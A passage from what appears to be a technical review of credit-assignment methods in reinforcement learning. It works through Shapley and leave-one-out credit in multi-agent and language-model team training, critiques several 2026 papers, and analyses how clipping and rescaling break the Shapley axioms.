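The theorem has two conditions. The agent must add up its credits without discounting them, because the return already includes the discount. Random events at different steps must also be independent, but any standard fully observed environment has an equivalent description in which they are.

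The experiments use the agent's current policy as the baseline during training. The real and simulated returns then have the same average, so the total credit averages zero for every policy, good or bad. The total can guide training only if we hold the baseline fixed while calculating each update.

The paper also states that multiplying each action's update by its own credit gives the same average update as multiplying every action's update by the return. This isn't exactly true under the paper's definitions. Suppose an agent opens a door half the time, walks through an open door half the time, and gets a reward of 1 for doing both. Once the door is open, walking through earns a credit of 0.375 and staying put earns −0.375. These differ by 0.75, although the rewards differ by 1, because the remaining 0.25 goes to opening the door. The update for walking through therefore points in the right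 direction but is only three quarters of the right size.

The experiments combined the credits with a method that replays the most important parts of past runs. In one test, an agent's first action led either to a branch where its last action determined the reward or to one where the reward was a coin toss. The other 98 or so actions didn't matter. Several existing methods did as well or better without added noise, but the new method succeeded most often when the researchers added noise with a standard deviation of 3 to every reward. It simulated one alternative run for each real run, which doubled the steps per episode, but it needed at most a quarter as many episodes.

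In another test, the agent had to choose correctly at every step of a chain while resisting a shortcut worth about half the final reward. Every run started with one successful example in memory. All the existing methods failed once the chain reached 15 steps, but the new method still worked at that length. It did worse on the longest chains because randomly replacing actions almost always broke the successful sequence. It also simulated 16 alternatives for each real run, so it needed fewer episodes but not fewer simulated steps in total. The agent needed both the credits and the replay method to succeed.

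These results are about one agent in small environments. The theorem doesn't carry over to five boats that each maximise their own credit, because one boat can still lose credit by doing something that gives another boat more.

### Mixing Shapley credit with a shared reward

*A Historical Interaction-Enhanced Shapley Policy Gradient Algorithm for Multi-Agent Credit Assignment* (Ding, Sun and colleagues, 2026) divides half of the team's value equally and the other half by the Shapley value, and compares this to a salary with a performance bonus. This is the halfway mixture that came from weakening the dummy axiom. An idle boat gets an equal share of the first half, which brings back some of the incentive to be lazy.

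Ding and colleagues also claim, incorrectly, that the mixture is in the core for convex games, meaning that no group could earn more alone than its members receive. If boat 1 earns 4 alone and boat 2 never adds anything, the game is convex, but the mixture gives boat 1 only 3 and boat 2 the other 1. The proof is wrong because it divides half of each group's own value equally among the group's members, whereas the mixture divides half of the full team's value equally among all the agents.

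The training update doesn't follow the half-and-half division closely. Each agent learns from the team's undivided estimated value and from an added term that makes past actions more likely if their estimated Shapley credit is high. The critic learns from the full team's actions, so its values for smaller groups are extrapolations.

The method did best on all 21 tasks in the comparison, which included simulated robots and pairs of robotic hands. Ding and colleagues ran each method with five random seeds. They also tested two modified versions on three of the tasks:

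- When they replaced the Shapley estimate in the added term with the team's value, performance dropped. This is evidence that the agent-specific credit helped, since the version still learned from past actions.
- When they trained agents on Shapley estimates alone, performance also dropped. They attribute this to the difficulty of estimating the credits when the agents' actions depend strongly on each other.

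The tests support combining an individual signal with a team signal. They don't show that the individual signal has to be a Shapley value, because no version used leave-one-out or Banzhaf credit instead.

### Credit for teams of language models

*Who Deserves the Reward?* introduces SHARP, a method for training a team in which a planner divides a question into subtasks, and workers use tools to complete them. The planner and workers are the same language model given different instructions. Each agent's reward combines three parts: whether the team's final answer is correct, the agent's own credit, and whether its tool calls are valid.

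Each worker's credit is a leave-one-out difference, which the paper describes as an approximation to the Shapley value. The credit is 1 if the answer is correct with the worker's part of the record and wrong without it, −1 if the reverse is true, and 0 if removing that part doesn't change whether the answer is correct. Efficiency doesn't hold, because the credits don't always add up to the value of the answer. If a correct answer needs two workers, each gets 1, although the answer is worth only 1 in total. If two workers find the same fact, both can get 0 for a correct answer.

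SHARP also leaves the other agents' recorded interactions in place when it removes a worker. If the planner has already repeated the worker's finding in a later instruction, the answer may stay correct and the worker may get no credit. The score without the worker can therefore depend on what the worker did, so the usual guarantee for leave-one-out credit doesn't strictly apply.

The strongest rival was MATPO, which trains a similar team on a shared reward. With the same 8-billion-parameter model, the scores were:

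| Benchmark | MATPO | SHARP |
|---|---|---|
| MuSiQue | 47.00 | 50.76 |
| GAIA-text | 31.65 | 33.70 |
| WebWalkerQA | 7.47 | 8.50 |
| FRAMES | 37.10 | 37.29 |
| **Average** | 30.81 | 32.56 |

More than half of the average gain comes from MuSiQue, a benchmark of questions that require several steps of reasoning. The score there was 47.00 without credits, 47.60 with credit for the planner only, 48.00 with credit for the workers only and 50.76 with both. The score without credits is the same as MATPO's, and if it comes from that system, the reward for valid tool calls may explain some of the 3.76-point gain from using both credits. Comparing SHARP's own versions avoids this problem. Adding worker credit to planner credit raised the score by 3.16 points. These results are good evidence that individual credit helps, but they don't test a Shapley division.

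After training, about 13% of worker calls had positive leave-one-out credit and 4% had negative credit. The other 83% had zero credit because removing any one of them did not change whether the answer was correct. Some of these calls may have been useless, while others may have duplicated useful work.

In *Breaking Winner-Takes-All*, Chen, Liang and colleagues (2026) use real Shapley values to handle such duplicates. The players are several answers that one language model gives to the same question. The group's score rises faster when correct answers use different reasoning than when they repeat each other. In one setting, four identical correct answers have a combined score of ln 5 = 1.61. The Shapley value gives each answer 0.40, while leave-one-out credit gives each only 0.22, because the other three would still score 1.39 without it.

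A 4-billion-parameter model trained this way averaged 46.9 on five sets of math problems, 8 points above DAPO, an established method. That comparison tests the new group score and the Shapley division together, so it doesn't show how much the division contributed.

### Clipping and rescaling

Designers often adjust credits before using them. Pei and colleagues, for example, set negative credits to zero in their trading system and mixed the rest with equal shares.

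In the earlier three-boat example, these steps start from credits of 3, 3 and −1, which add up to the team's score of 5. Setting the −1 to zero raises the total to 6. Converting the credits to shares gives 50%, 50% and 0%, and averaging them with equal shares gives 42%, 42% and 17%, so the boat with negative credit receives a sixth of the total.

Clipping also breaks additivity. Suppose a boat gets −1 for leaving its area and +1 for covering an attacker. Its combined credit is 0, but if we clip the two credits before adding them, it gets 1.

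The common adjustments affect the axioms as follows, assuming that we start with exact Shapley credits.

| Adjustment | Efficiency | Symmetry | Dummy | Additivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Set negative credits to zero | fails | holds | holds | fails |
| Clip, then rescale to the team's score | holds | holds | holds | fails |
| Mix with equal shares of the team's score | holds | holds | fails | holds |
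| Subtract each agent's own average and divide by its own spread | fails | fails | fails | fails |

SHARP applies the adjustment in the last row to each agent's combined reward, comparing that reward across several attempts at the same question. Suppose two agents both get a credit of 1 in one attempt. If the first usually gets 0 and the second usually gets 2, the adjustment gives the first a positive number and the second a negative one, so symmetry fails.

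An adjustment that breaks the axioms can still be harmless for training. Subtracting an agent's average credit doesn't change which of its actions look better than usual, and dividing by the spread of its credits mostly changes the size of the update. But the division also magnifies noise. If an idle boat's credits vary between −0.01 and 0.01 because of reward model errors, rescaling makes those errors as large as another boat's real successes and failures.

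Clipping negative credits to zero removes information that training needs. A boat that lowers the score by 2 gets the same credit as a boat that does nothing, so training on that credit doesn't favor doing nothing over doing harm. To calculate the planner's credit, SHARP sets negative worker credits to zero and takes a value proportional to the average over all the workers. The planner gets the same credit whether a second worker is harmful or useless, although the reward for a correct answer can still discourage harmful calls.

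Clipping makes more sense if the credits serve as fixed shares of the team's score, because a negative share would train a boat to lower that score. A boat with a positive share still learns to raise the team's score, and the share changes only the size of its updates. A share of zero stops a boat from learning at all, so one that starts badly might never improve.

Rescaling can even discourage correct answers. Chen and colleagues redistribute a group's total reward in proportion to its Shapley credits, then subtract the group's average. If three of four correct answers are identical and the fourth is completely different, the rewards in the setting above become 0.89 for each of the three and 1.33 for the fourth. The average is 1, so training makes the three identical answers less likely, even though they are correct and all the original credits were positive. Chen and colleagues intend this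 effect because they want varied answers.

Pei and colleagues used their adjusted credits to weight the agents' portfolios, not to train the agents. They compared these weights with equal weights, keeping the portfolios and risk controls the same. The credits raised the Sharpe ratio, a measure of return relative to risk, in all five runs, by an average of 0.137. This comparison shows the effect of the weighting but not of the Shapley value alone, because the weights also include the other adjustments.

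### Automatic scores and human judgements

None of these experiments trained a team on Shapley shares of people's judgements. SHARP checked answers automatically, Ding and colleagues used rewards from simulators, and the trading system used market returns. Kim and colleagues used labels that came from a script and applied to individual boats.

Human judgement would make the credits harder to calculate. A program can easily rescore an answer with each worker removed in turn, but a person would have to judge every altered version. If a reward model judges them instead, its errors affect the credits, especially leave-one-out credits.

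A direct test with Kim and colleagues' boats would start with human scores for full-team runs and for some runs with boats missing. Researchers could then train one swarm on the team's score, another on leave-one-out credit and a third on Shapley credit, using the same reward model and total number of simulated steps. New human judgements of the trained swarms would show whether dividing the feedback had helped.
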